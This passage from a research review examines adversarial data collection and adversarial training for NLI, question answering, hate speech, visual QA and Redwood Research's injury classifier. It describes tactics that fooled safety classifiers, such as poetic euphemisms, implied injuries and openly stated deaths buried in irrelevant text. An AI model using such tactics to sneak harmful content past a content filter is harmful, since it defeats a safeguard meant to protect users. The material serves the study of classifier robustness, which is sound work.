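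The guarantee ends beyond that point. For some problems, the vote's error rate stays at or above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds follow, because later models can lose what earlier ones learned. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process 50 times on SNLI, giving more weight to the examples each model got wrong. The error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

This does not contradict the twenty-round study, where adversarial data took the lead only after the fourth round. The theorem shows that progress can stall, and it applies to a vote among models, not to the latest model. The simulation also reused a fixed set of sentences, whereas human writers can invent kinds of statements not in the dataset.

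Their result about wrong labels is more practical. If the share of randomly labelled examples is greater than ε, they can come to make up a substantial part of the training data, because no model can learn to predict them and so each round can collect them again. Labels therefore need careful checking in long collection efforts, particularly once the model makes few genuine mistakes.

A four-round study of German hate speech shows a benefit beyond the collected attacks, though with a weaker design. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) changed the writers' method each round. The writers first invented examples freely, then checked translated English attacks, then checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and finally edited earlier examples to change the correct label. Training on all four rounds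 raised the classifier's score by 18 to 20 points on both the new dataset's test set and HateCheck, an earlier challenge set built by Röttger and other researchers. Performance on ordinary web data fell slightly.

The study had no matched standard data, so the 18 to 20 points measure improvement over the original classifier, not transfer as defined here. In a smaller but more informative comparison, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from each round separately, then 800 drawn from all four. The best single round raised accuracy on HateCheck by 2.8 points, while the mixture raised it by 9.8. Some of that difference may reflect a better balance of labels, since only 1.5% of the newspaper examples were hateful, compared with nearly three quarters of those in the translation round. But the first round was already well balanced and still produced only the 2.8-point gain. Changing how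 people attack may therefore matter more than collecting more attacks of the same kind.

Recent projects with many rounds mostly use attacks generated by software. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran ten rounds against a model that checks AI agents' actions, and found that updating the attack strategies cut attack success in familiar settings by 24.1% compared with keeping them fixed. In *Adversarial Arena*, ten university teams built attacking and defending bots for a tournament. Training on the resulting conversations improved an open model's scores on two outside cybersecurity tests, one of which measures how securely a model writes code. Limited coverage, which is obvious with only ten paragraphs, is a problem here too. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes the poor generalisation of current methods partly to small, finite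 datasets that cannot cover the diversity of natural language.

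## Tests of adversarially trained models on other datasets and challenge sets

Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round study covered only ten paragraphs, so its null results on other texts are weak evidence about larger datasets. Other researchers have trained models on adversarial data about thousands of texts or images and tested them on material collected for other purposes. In the best-controlled comparison, replacing part of an ordinary NLI training set with Adversarial NLI raised accuracy on seven of eight unseen tests. But none of the studies assigned writers at random, and some of the gains came on challenge sets that test weaknesses the attackers had already exploited.

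### Adversarial NLI at equal size

To rule out the effect of extra data, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of RoBERTa on the same number of examples. They trained one on all of the roughly 943,000 pairs in SNLI and MNLI. For the other, they replaced about a sixth of those pairs with the whole Adversarial NLI training set. The replacement raised accuracy from 48.0% to 73.3% on first-round attacks, from 24.8% to 42.4% on second-round attacks and from 31.1% to 40.5% on third-round attacks.

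Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, going from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI and staying at about 91% on MNLI. The safer conclusion is that the swap did not reduce accuracy, though Nie and colleagues count the result as an improvement. Accuracy did fall when all of the ordinary data was replaced. RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 83.5% on SNLI, against 92.6% after training on SNLI and MNLI, though the ordinary set was almost six times as large.

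Some of the gain on attacks may come from clues in the attackers' wording. Nie and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa that were given only the writer's statement, not the passage. With Adversarial NLI in the training data, the statement-only model scored 46.3% on second-round attacks and 42.8% on third-round attacks, while the model given both statement and passage scored only 48.9% and 44.4%. A statement-only model trained on just SNLI and MNLI scored 29.4% and 32.2%, so adversarial training helped a good deal even without the passage.

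Nie and colleagues conclude that the later rounds are extremely hard. Selecting statements that fool RoBERTa could also have created new clues to the labels. If RoBERTa associates "not" with contradiction, the statements that fool it will often contain "not" and have some other label, and the next model can learn that reversed pattern. It would be useless on a test whose statements weren't selected to fool RoBERTa. This is less of a concern for first-round attacks, on which the full model scored 73.8% and the statement-only model 49.7%.

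### Which stress tests improved

Nie and colleagues also tested their models on two outside challenge sets. SNLI-Hard consists of SNLI pairs that a statement-only classifier gets wrong. The NLI stress tests cover six weaknesses. The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER-NLI with RoBERTa trained on those three plus Adversarial NLI. Where there are two scores, the second is for kinds of text missing from MNLI's training data.

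| Test | Accuracy without Adversarial NLI (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 | +18.5 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 / 77.2 | 85.9 / 82.1 | +4.3 / +4.9 |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5 | 84.7 | +0.2 |
| Length | 88.0 / 88.5 | 88.4 / 88.5 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
| Negation | 61.9 / 61.9 | 62.2 / 61.9 | +0.3 / 0.0 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 / 86.5 | 86.3 / 86.7 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
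| Word overlap | 67.9 / 66.2 | 67.4 / 65.6 | −0.5 / −0.6 |

Nie and colleagues write that the new data seem particularly useful for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and word overlap, but their scores support only the first two. RoBERTa does far better than the older comparison model on negation and word overlap even without any adversarial data, so that difference comes from the model.

The training sets in this comparison differ in size because Adversarial NLI added about 14% to a set of more than a million pairs. That difference is unlikely to explain a gain of 18.5 points on one test and no gain on four others.

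The design of the stress tests offers a better explanation. The numerical and antonym tests require a skill, while the negation and word-overlap tests measure whether irrelevant words distract the model. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of ordinary statements, and the word-overlap test adds "and true is true". A crowdworker trying to write a convincing statement would have little reason to add such phrases, so the training data probably contained nothing like them.

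Attackers often used numbers. Nie and colleagues had an expert label 500 successful attacks from each round, and numerical or quantitative reasoning appeared in 38% of the first-round sample, 32% of the second and 10% of the third. Between 13% and 27% of attacks depended on word meanings, including synonyms and antonyms.

The numerical stress test came from different authors and had a different format, but it probed a weakness that the attackers had already found, so an ordinary dataset with as many numerical statements might have produced the same gain. Some skill still seems to have transferred between kinds of numerical problem, because the attackers mostly wrote about dates and ages, while the test uses algebra word problems.

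Robustness also does not always transfer when the training attacks and the test share a named category. The expert placed 18% to 27% of the attacks in the category of "standard" inferences, which includes negation, conjunctions and comparisons, but performance on the negation test did not improve.

### Eight more tests of inference

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from researchers who were promoting a rival method. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on many combinations of NLI datasets. One combination replaced part of MNLI's 393,000 examples with Adversarial NLI and kept the total the same. Others made similar swaps with FEVER-NLI and with WANLI, the researchers' own dataset. The table shows accuracy on the six tests that were unseen in every condition.

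| Unseen test | MNLI only (%) | With Adversarial NLI (%) | With FEVER-NLI (%) | With WANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (expert-chosen phenomena) | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| HANS (word-overlap shortcuts) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 77.0 |
| Winograd NLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| NQ-NLI (answers to search queries) | 62.3 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
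| BIG-Bench (four small entailment tasks) | 64.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 63.7 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 72.0 |

Training on Adversarial NLI raised the average by 4.9 points. It also raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.3% on FEVER-NLI's test set and from 64.6% to 66.0% on WANLI's, and only the results on the diagnostics got worse.

Extra data cannot explain the improvement, because the training sets were the same size. Adding Adversarial NLI to all of MNLI helped less on most of these tests than replacing part of MNLI with it. Not every second dataset helps, since swapping in FEVER-NLI lowered the average score slightly. Like most of Adversarial NLI, FEVER-NLI pairs Wikipedia passages with statements that people wrote.

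The size of the gain is less certain. Without QNLI, the average gain falls to 2.7 points, and the MNLI-only model's score on QNLI was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the six tests have only two labels, entailment and everything else. A model can improve on such a test by answering "entailment" more or less often, without getting better at recognizing entailment. Liu and colleagues report one score per condition and no spread between training runs, so differences of a point or two, including the one on HANS, may be noise.

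On HANS, changing the model improved accuracy far more than adding adversarial data. In the original HANS study, BERT trained on MNLI failed nearly all of the misleading pairs, which make up half the test. RoBERTa trained on MNLI alone reached 78.1% overall, and adding Adversarial NLI raised this by 1.8 points. If an old model trained on ordinary data were compared with a new one trained on adversarial data, the improvement would be attributed to the adversarial data even though it came mostly from pretraining.

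WANLI did better than Adversarial NLI on all six tests, though it replaced only 103,000 examples, compared with 163,000 for Adversarial NLI. To build it, Liu and colleagues first looked for MNLI pairs on which a model's confidence varied widely during training. They gave groups of similar pairs to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, which wrote new pairs with the same pattern. For example, it turned a pair about a 5% chance of no defects and a 95% chance of a defect into one about 1% of seats being vacant and 99% occupied. Software kept the new pairs likely to be most ambiguous for the model, and crowdworkers labelled them and occasionally revised the wording.

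Although nobody in that process tried to fool a model, training on WANLI alone raised accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 32.4% to 41.1%. A model trained on Adversarial NLI itself reached 55.2%. Data that no attacker wrote can therefore provide some protection against human attackers. WANLI is not ordinary data, though. Liu and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to imitate and which to keep, so the comparison is between two ways of using a model to find hard examples. They argue that people and models should collaborate instead of competing, and their results on these tests support that view.

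### Questions written against weaker and stronger models

Bartolo and colleagues collected three training sets that can be used to test how the strength of the attacked model affects transfer. Each has 10,000 questions that fooled one model, either BiDAF (the weakest), BERT, or RoBERTa (the strongest). The comparison set has 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. All scores are F1, averaged over ten training runs.

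| Training questions | BERT on SQuAD | BERT on Natural Questions | RoBERTa on SQuAD | RoBERTa on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.6 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 71.7 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

The ordinary training set has an advantage on SQuAD because both come from the same source. None of the four training sets comes from Natural Questions, and on that test the questions that fooled BiDAF gave the best results for both models, with gains of 1.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. On both tests, scores then fell as the model that the questions were written to fool got stronger. The questions that fooled RoBERTa also took longer to write than those that fooled BiDAF, yet they transferred less well to ordinary questions.

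Bartolo and colleagues attribute the decline to the questions becoming less like ordinary ones. They classified 100 questions from each dataset and found that the passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions in SQuAD, 42% of those in Natural Questions, and 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. Questions written to fool the stronger models more often required outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

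Errors in the training data may also contribute. The share of questions that checkers could not answer rose with the strength of the attacked model, and the researchers removed such questions only from the validation and test sets. RoBERTa was the strongest model attacked, so the training set of questions that fooled it probably contains the most bad questions.

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a weaker model, helped it answer questions that had fooled RoBERTa almost as much as training on that second kind of question did. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, it scored 22.1 when trained on ordinary questions, 39.9 when trained on those that had fooled BiDAF, and 41.0 when trained on those that had fooled RoBERTa. A team that replaces its model can therefore still use the adversarial questions it collected against the old one.

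The drop in SQuAD score disappeared when the researchers added the adversarial questions to the full set of 87,599 ordinary ones. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without them, and its score on the hardest attacks rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. The training sets with adversarial questions were larger, but only by about a ninth.

The largest gains were on DROP, the adversarial dataset with many numerical questions. BERT scored 28.9 after ordinary training and between 47.4 and 50.6 after adversarial training. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, make up 60% of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues classified, but only 11% of the questions that fooled BiDAF and 1% of those that fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT still raised its score by 18.7 points. Shared comparison questions might account for the last three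 points of the largest gain, but the rest must come from something broader, perhaps from less reliance on matching wording between question and passage.

BiDAF, which is not pretrained, learned almost nothing from the adversarial questions that helped a pretrained model. Its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to about 20 with each adversarial training set.

These results are more favourable to adversarial data than those of the randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, which found worse performance on most unfamiliar sources. The change of writers since SQuAD could explain some of the advantage on Natural Questions, but it cannot explain the decline from BiDAF to RoBERTa, because all three adversarial sets came from the same project.

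### Hate speech and HateCheck

The biggest improvement on an outside challenge set was in hate-speech detection. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. The first model they attacked was trained on existing public datasets and scored 60% on HateCheck. The fourth was trained on those datasets plus the entries from the first three rounds, and scored 95%.

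HateCheck contains 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one way of expressing hate or one kind of harmless text that resembles it. The first model's accuracy was below the 69% that a classifier would get by labeling every text hateful. The fourth model did much better. It correctly classified 93% of the harmless texts, compared with 48% for Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier.

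HateCheck was not fully independent of the training data. Before the second round, the researchers gave the annotators a list of 22 kinds of tricky content to try, taken from earlier research. HateCheck's designers, who included Vidgen, had drawn on similar research. Vidgen and colleagues warn about this and found 21 entries that matched HateCheck texts apart from capitals and punctuation. These duplicates are too few to matter much, but the results could have been affected by the training data and the test targeting the same weaknesses.

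From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by changing existing ones just enough to reverse the label. They got no feedback from a classifier, so these entries were not attacks on a model. For example, they might replace a minority group with "the local council" or turn an insult into its denial. HateCheck's harmless texts differ from hateful ones in much the same way, so the model could have learned what it needed for HateCheck from these edits, without any adversarial data collection.

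The intermediate results help to separate these effects. The second model had learned only from first-round attacks, written before the list and before any edited pairs. It got 91% of the hateful texts right and 67% of the harmless ones, which works out to about 84% overall:

0.69 × 91% + 0.31 × 67% ≈ 84%.

Roughly 24 of the 35 points came from free-form attacks, which is good evidence of a benefit beyond the listed weaknesses. But nearly two thirds of the first-round entries were hateful, and the second model did worse than the first on harmless texts. The rise to 93% came only after the later rounds, which included edited pairs and equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries.

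No one collected a matching set of ordinary posts, so it is unclear how much of the 24 points depended on annotators attacking a model. The old public datasets had inconsistent origins, and 11,157 carefully labelled new examples might have helped however people wrote them. The annotators' habits also mattered, since performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested on entries from annotators they had excluded from training. Nie and colleagues had seen a much smaller difference with their larger pool of crowdworkers.

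### Questions about images

In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Crowdworkers fooled the models in fewer than two tries on average in all three rounds, and retraining the models did not make them harder to fool. The researchers then added 142,100 adversarial questions to the ordinary training data of UNITER, a pretrained model for images and text, and tested it on six existing robustness benchmarks.

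The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.4% on rephrased questions, from 54.5% to 55.1% on one test of logical combinations such as "not" and "and", and from 50.0% to 51.4% on another. A score for consistency between a question and its simpler sub-questions rose from 56.8 to 57.9. None of these comparisons controls for the extra data, which could easily produce a gain of one point.

The last two benchmarks use edited pictures. In one, software removes an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. UNITER's rate of unwarranted answer changes fell from 40.0% to 38.4%. Li and colleagues link this improvement to counting, which featured in nearly 30% of the attacks they sampled. But if practice at counting were responsible, UNITER should also have improved on the other benchmark, where software removes one of the objects being counted. Its error rate there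 barely moved, from 8.44% to 8.43%.

UNITER gained little robustness that could transfer. Adversarial training raised its score on new attacks only from 18.8% to 24.1%. On third-round attacks, it scored 23.3% with the picture, and a version without the picture scored 22.8%. As with BiDAF, the problem may be the model rather than the questions, and a model with better image processing might have learned more from the same data.

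### Current models on Adversarial NLI

All of these scores are outdated. RoBERTa and UNITER were designed to be trained separately for each task, whereas general-purpose language models can attempt Adversarial NLI from a written instruction.

Large language models took some time to do well on the third-round examples of ANLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from Meta and Mistral, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The larger ones far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, but none scored above 70%, even with solved examples in the prompt.

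In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer models in November 2026 without showing them solved examples. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2% over the three rounds, and GPT-4o averaged 71.4%. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, scored 77.9% on a smaller sample. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the best achievable score is probably higher.

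The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released, which was trained on Adversarial NLI, scored 56.1% in the same study, well below Qwen but above OLMo 3 7B, which scored 51.4% with about twenty times as many parameters. Training on an attack style can evidently make up for much weaker general ability when a model is tested on that style. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from the wording clues described above, which a model without such training could not have learned.

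The newer scores cannot show whether adversarial training data still helps, because they come from models that differ in size, pretraining and much else. Most developers also do not disclose whether they trained on Adversarial NLI, which has been public since 2019. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this only for OLMo, whose makers publish their pretraining data. That data contained the source passages for more than 70% of first- and second-round examples, but almost none of the attackers' longer statements. Madaan and colleagues found no sign that leaked examples had inflated scores in two models they trained themselves.

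In the 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test pairs, which often leaves a person unable to answer. The models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, and between 14% and 29% on Adversarial NLI. The attackers' examples seem to contain fewer clues in their remaining words, as the inventors of the method had hoped, which should make them better training material as well as a better test. To check whether they are better for training, researchers would have to train two copies of a current model, one on Adversarial NLI and one on equally many ordinary pairs, and compare them on attacks that neither had seen. OLMo would suit this experiment because researchers can inspect its existing training data.

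## Attacks by people with software tools

Unlike a fixed test set, a person attacking a model can change tactics when one fails, and software makes that search faster. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long people took to fool a classifier with and without such software, before and after adversarial training. Training doubled the time, but this does not measure transfer because the final classifier had already trained on attacks made with the same software. The evidence on transfer comes from an intermediate classifier trained only on attacks written without the software. It was harder to fool with the software than the original classifier was, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

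### Keeping injuries out of stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a task in which a single failure would count as a catastrophe. They had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth in which no one was injured. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and if the score was above a set limit, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier. The failures that mattered were sentences describing an injury that the classifier let through (false negatives).

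The project relied on human attackers largely because people had to judge what counted as an injury. A program can keep altering a sentence until the classifier accepts it, but someone then has to check that the altered sentence still describes an injury.

The baseline classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, with 304 million parameters. It learned from 166,210 snippets, each a three-sentence opening and its continuation. About 10% contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues then set the limit on the classifier's score at about 0.2%, as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At that limit the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Such mistakes matter little in this task, because the system can usually generate another sentence.

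### Three additions to the training data

The first attackers were contractors who worked unaided. They typed an opening and a continuation and watched the classifier's score. They could submit the text if it scored below 5% and they believed it was injurious. This produced 1,492 training examples.

The researchers then used GPT-3 to paraphrase these attacks, changing names and details. They kept only the versions the classifier accepted, and people labelled them again. Only about a fifth of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training set contained an injury, so the classifier had correctly accepted most of them.

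For the last addition, contractors rewrote existing violent snippets using software that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements. They produced 4,904 training examples.

After each addition, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets and trained a new classifier, so each of the four learned from 166,210 examples.

| Classifier | Examples added at this step | Trained on tool-assisted attacks? | Injuries missed in ordinary stories (of 2,447) | Harmless snippets rejected |
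|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 2 | 25.5% |
| Unaided | 1,492 written by people | No | 3 | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 reworded by GPT-3 | No | 2 | 27.8% |
| Final | 4,904 rewritten with the tool | Yes | 2 | 24.5% |

Comparing the unaided classifier with the baseline gives a clean test of transfer, because both were trained on the same number of examples and neither was trained on tool-assisted attacks.

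### From unaided attacks to tool-assisted ones

Ziegler and colleagues had contractors attack all four classifiers with the tool. Each day they randomly assigned every contractor a classifier, without revealing which one it was. Other contractors then checked whether the texts that got past the classifier described an injury. Because the contractors made new attacks against each classifier, the comparison avoids the selection effect that distorts results on a fixed set of attacks.

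The time per successful attack rose with each successive classifier. Attackers using the tool therefore took longer to fool the classifier trained on unaided attacks than to fool the baseline, so some robustness did transfer, as measured by attack time instead of failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues plot the times for the two intermediate classifiers without printing the values, which must lie between the baseline's 13 minutes and the final classifier's 26. Even a small increase would be notable, because the unaided attacks made up less than 1% of the training data.

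Two less formal observations suggest that the increase was modest. While contractors were collecting the tool-assisted training examples, they at first needed 13 minutes per success against a classifier already trained on earlier attacks. After the researchers retrained it on the first batch of tool-assisted examples, the contractors needed 22 minutes. Training on the tool's own attacks thus made the classifier clearly harder to fool. Before that, despite its training on the earlier attacks, it was about as easy to fool as the baseline was in the later test, which also took 13 minutes per success. The two 13-minute figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contractors had more practice by the time of the test and the labelling rules had changed.

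The other observation comes from a single contractor, who attacked a classifier trained on unaided attacks and paraphrases. The contractor succeeded about once every 20 minutes with the tool, but only once in three and a half hours without it. This difference is what one would expect if robustness transferred poorly, but the evidence comes from one person and includes only one unaided success. The difference was much smaller in a larger experiment.

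The two styles are also more alike than their names suggest. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, described the tactics the contractors settled on after euphemisms and double negatives failed. One was to state what had to happen to prevent an injury and then mention that it did not happen. Another was to describe the injury poetically, such as by calling blood "wine-colored wetness". Surge AI writes that its team could "double down" on a line of attack once they found that it worked.

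The tool speeds up the wording of such tricks, but people still think of most of them. In one tool-assisted attack on the unaided classifier, a character named John promises to text a friend about the weather if he wounds his target. The final sentence is a text message forecasting snow. The classifier had to connect the message with the promise, and the wording would have little effect on how hard that was. Some of the transfer probably came from tactics that the two attack styles share, so the transfer gives little reason to expect protection against someone who uses the tool differently.

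### A doubling of attack time

The project's best-known figures compare only the baseline and the final classifier. They come from a smaller experiment in which contractors attacked both, with and without the tool. The table shows the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
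| Final | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training about doubled the time attacks took in both columns. The final classifier had trained on both attack styles, so both columns measure resistance to familiar styles.

The tool offset most of the protection gained from training. Someone with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, only slightly longer than someone without it needed to fool the baseline. A team that tested its trained model only with unaided attackers would measure 44 minutes and greatly overestimate the protection against better-equipped attackers.

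In its original announcement in May 2022, Redwood Research said that finding one failure of the baseline by labelling randomly drawn sentences would have cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors looking for failures without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. The table supports this objection, since contractors were only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with the tool as without it.

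Readers also disputed whether a doubling counts as robustness. One commenter argued that the first doubling is probably much easier to achieve than later ones, and had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. The objection is strong for a task in which a single failure is supposed to be catastrophic. At the same rate of pay, finding a failure costs about $16 with the final classifier, up from $8. The time needed would have to double seven more times before one success took an attacker more than a 40-hour week. A Redwood researcher replied that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 labelled rewrites were not many for a model of that size.

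### Old failures that persisted

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the tool-assisted attacks that contractors had written against the others. Later classifiers caught most attacks aimed at earlier ones, but earlier classifiers missed most attacks aimed at later ones.

Most of the attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the baseline, so they exploited weaknesses that existed before adversarial training rather than ones that training had created. Training had blocked some of the easier ways to disguise an injury, but the contractors found others that still worked.

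Selection cannot explain the baseline's failures, because these texts were chosen to fool another classifier. Selection does exaggerate how much adversarial training helped against the attacks on the baseline, since a different classifier would have caught some of them even without that training.

Some contractors would probably have found any easy new failures that training introduced, since each spent a whole day on one classifier, watching its scores, and could learn tricks that worked only on that one. They might have missed failures that required an unfamiliar tactic, because they tended to reuse the ones they knew. Redwood Research concluded that training fixed problems "without introducing many new ones", which seems right for the kinds of attack that people tried. The conclusion also fits the training method, since each classifier was trained on all the earlier attacks and had little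 opportunity to forget them.

### No measurable change on ordinary stories

Adversarial training did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary stories. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of 100,033 randomly drawn snippets.

With so few failures, the test could not have detected even a large improvement. Halving the failure rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, which could easily happen by chance. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also compared the classifiers at looser limits, where all of them miss more injuries, and again saw no meaningful difference. This is better evidence that training neither helped nor hurt much on ordinary text. Redwood Research was not surprised by the lack of improvement, because the attacks look quite different from a typical story.

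Four snippets account for all nine misses in the table. All four classifiers missed a line about "remembering your past life", which implies that someone died. The first three also missed a sentence that plainly mentions a dead character, which the final classifier caught. The final classifier's only other miss on ordinary stories was a remark that a man "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which the first three flagged. That miss is debatable, because the remark may mean only that he had been drinking.

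### Flagrant failures

In most of the contractors' successful attacks, the injury was indirect or open to argument. One typical attack on the final classifier opens with a woman clumsily cutting a man's throat. In the last sentence, she explains that her companion had made it look easy the day before. This implies an earlier victim, but even a careful reader could miss it. Such failures are borderline, unlike flagrant ones, in which the text states outright that someone is hurt or killed.

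The attacks on the more heavily trained classifiers tended to be less flagrant, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign of increased robustness. Training would have been beneficial if it had removed the worst failures first, but their appendix describes a flagrant failure that one of the researchers found with the tool after about an hour.

In September 2022, the paper's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, published a reassessment under the username dmz. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) reports that a colleague needed only about 40 minutes to find another injurious text that the classifier passed. The text opens with a couple talking quietly about flowers and a garden. Then the man's eyes explode and "he died instantly", after shouting some advice about patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier gave the text a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough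 to pass even the strict limit.

There were other versions of this attack. The example in the paper's appendix opens almost the same way, except that the man's heart explodes and he recommends camouflaged ships. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an outside account of the project, quotes another, in which a brick kills the man and his last words advertise game releases.

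These texts describe the injury openly but surround it with irrelevant material, which exploits a different weakness from the one most contractors exploited. The researchers used the same tool as the contractors, so training on attacks made with a tool does not protect against every attack people can make with it. Training on Adversarial NLI likewise did little to protect models against irrelevant phrases.

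Even a flagrant failure may be specific to the model that people attacked. A reader of the reassessment gave the exploding-eyes text to GPT-3, which answered correctly when told to go through the text step by step but wrongly when asked directly. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because the text came from an attack on Redwood's classifier. Thomas argued that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure of GPT-3 by attacking it with the same tool, which nobody in the discussion had tried.

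### Signs of an attack

According to the reassessment, the classifier had barely learned to recognise the contractors' attacks as injurious. With a 50% cut-off for calling a text injurious, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set as harmless. In the training set, 79% of such rewrites were labelled "injurious", apparently including doubtful cases, which the researchers treated as injurious.

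Yet at the strict limit, the paper reports very low false negative rates on validation examples of every attack style that a classifier had trained on. Both results can be true only if the final classifier gave most of the injurious rewrites a score between about 0.2% and 50%. Training had therefore raised their scores just enough for the classifier to reject them at the strict limit, but it would have accepted nearly all of them at a more ordinary cut-off.

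That pattern fits dmz's suspicion that much of the apparent robustness came from "telltale signs" of the attacks. The classifier may have learned to give higher scores to texts that looked like the contractors' work, without getting better at detecting injuries. About 10% of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites, even excluding the doubtful cases. Raising the score of any text with the odd phrasing of a rewrite would therefore have improved the classifier's performance in training.

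The unaided classifier could not have learned signs specific to the tool, so its smaller gain is somewhat more convincing than the final classifier's doubling. It could still have learned habits that contractors showed with or without the tool, such as a preference for indirect description. Checking whether a classifier also rejects harmless texts written in the attackers' style would test for reliance on either. The paraphrases may have reduced this reliance, because four fifths of them were harmless texts derived from attacks.

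Ziegler was already cautious in an August 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler said the project had made gains against the attacks it trained on but had likely made little progress against some others.

### Small models, borderline examples and infrequent retraining

The reassessment suggests several other reasons for the weak results, including that the classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Its low scores on the rewrites support this, as does an informal finding in the paper that showing the classifier each human-written attack three to five times as often had almost no effect. But the low scores come from validation examples, so they show that the classifier failed to generalise to new rewrites, not that it couldn't fit the ones it trained on. Scores on the training examples would have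 been a more direct test.

A larger model would probably have understood more of the stories and made fewer mistakes, but adversarial training would not necessarily have been more useful, because the larger model's baseline would have improved too. dmz similarly argues that a classifier lacks ability if it misses an injury because it doesn't follow the plot, and that fixing this with a bigger model would have taught the researchers little about making a capable system behave reliably.

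The choice of training examples seems a better explanation for the flagrant failures. Contractors were instructed to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to write an injury that barely counts as one. Early in the tool-assisted phase, other contractors labelled only 40% of the submissions as clearly injurious, with 30% doubtful and 30% harmless. Feedback raised the clear cases to 70%, but many of those were still borderline. Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. He proposed defining the failures that matter narrowly and using a wider definition for training to provide a safety margin.

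Borderline examples may also help explain why the classifier learned so little, since people disagreed about their labels. They also affected the final tests, which had no "unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so many doubtful attacks counted as successes. The 13 and 26 minutes are therefore how long contractors took to find a text that labellers would call injurious when they had to choose. Contractors would presumably have needed longer to find a flagrant one. It is unknown whether training on flagrant failures would have removed them, and the reassessment lists this among the questions that Redwood planned to study next.

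The researchers also retrained the target only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using a tactic long after discovering it. dmz expects that frequent retraining would have forced them to try new tactics, and that the target would eventually have caught texts recognisable as attacks. This is plausible, but the benefit could be small. In Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round study, whose writers had no such software, updating the target added little to ALBERT's accuracy.

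Redwood did not vary these factors separately, so the results cannot show which one mattered most. According to the reassessment, the project is also not evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because better choices might have produced a better classifier. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program can check, and added a note to its original announcement calling the tone "overly positive".

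### Later work with tools and with Redwood's data

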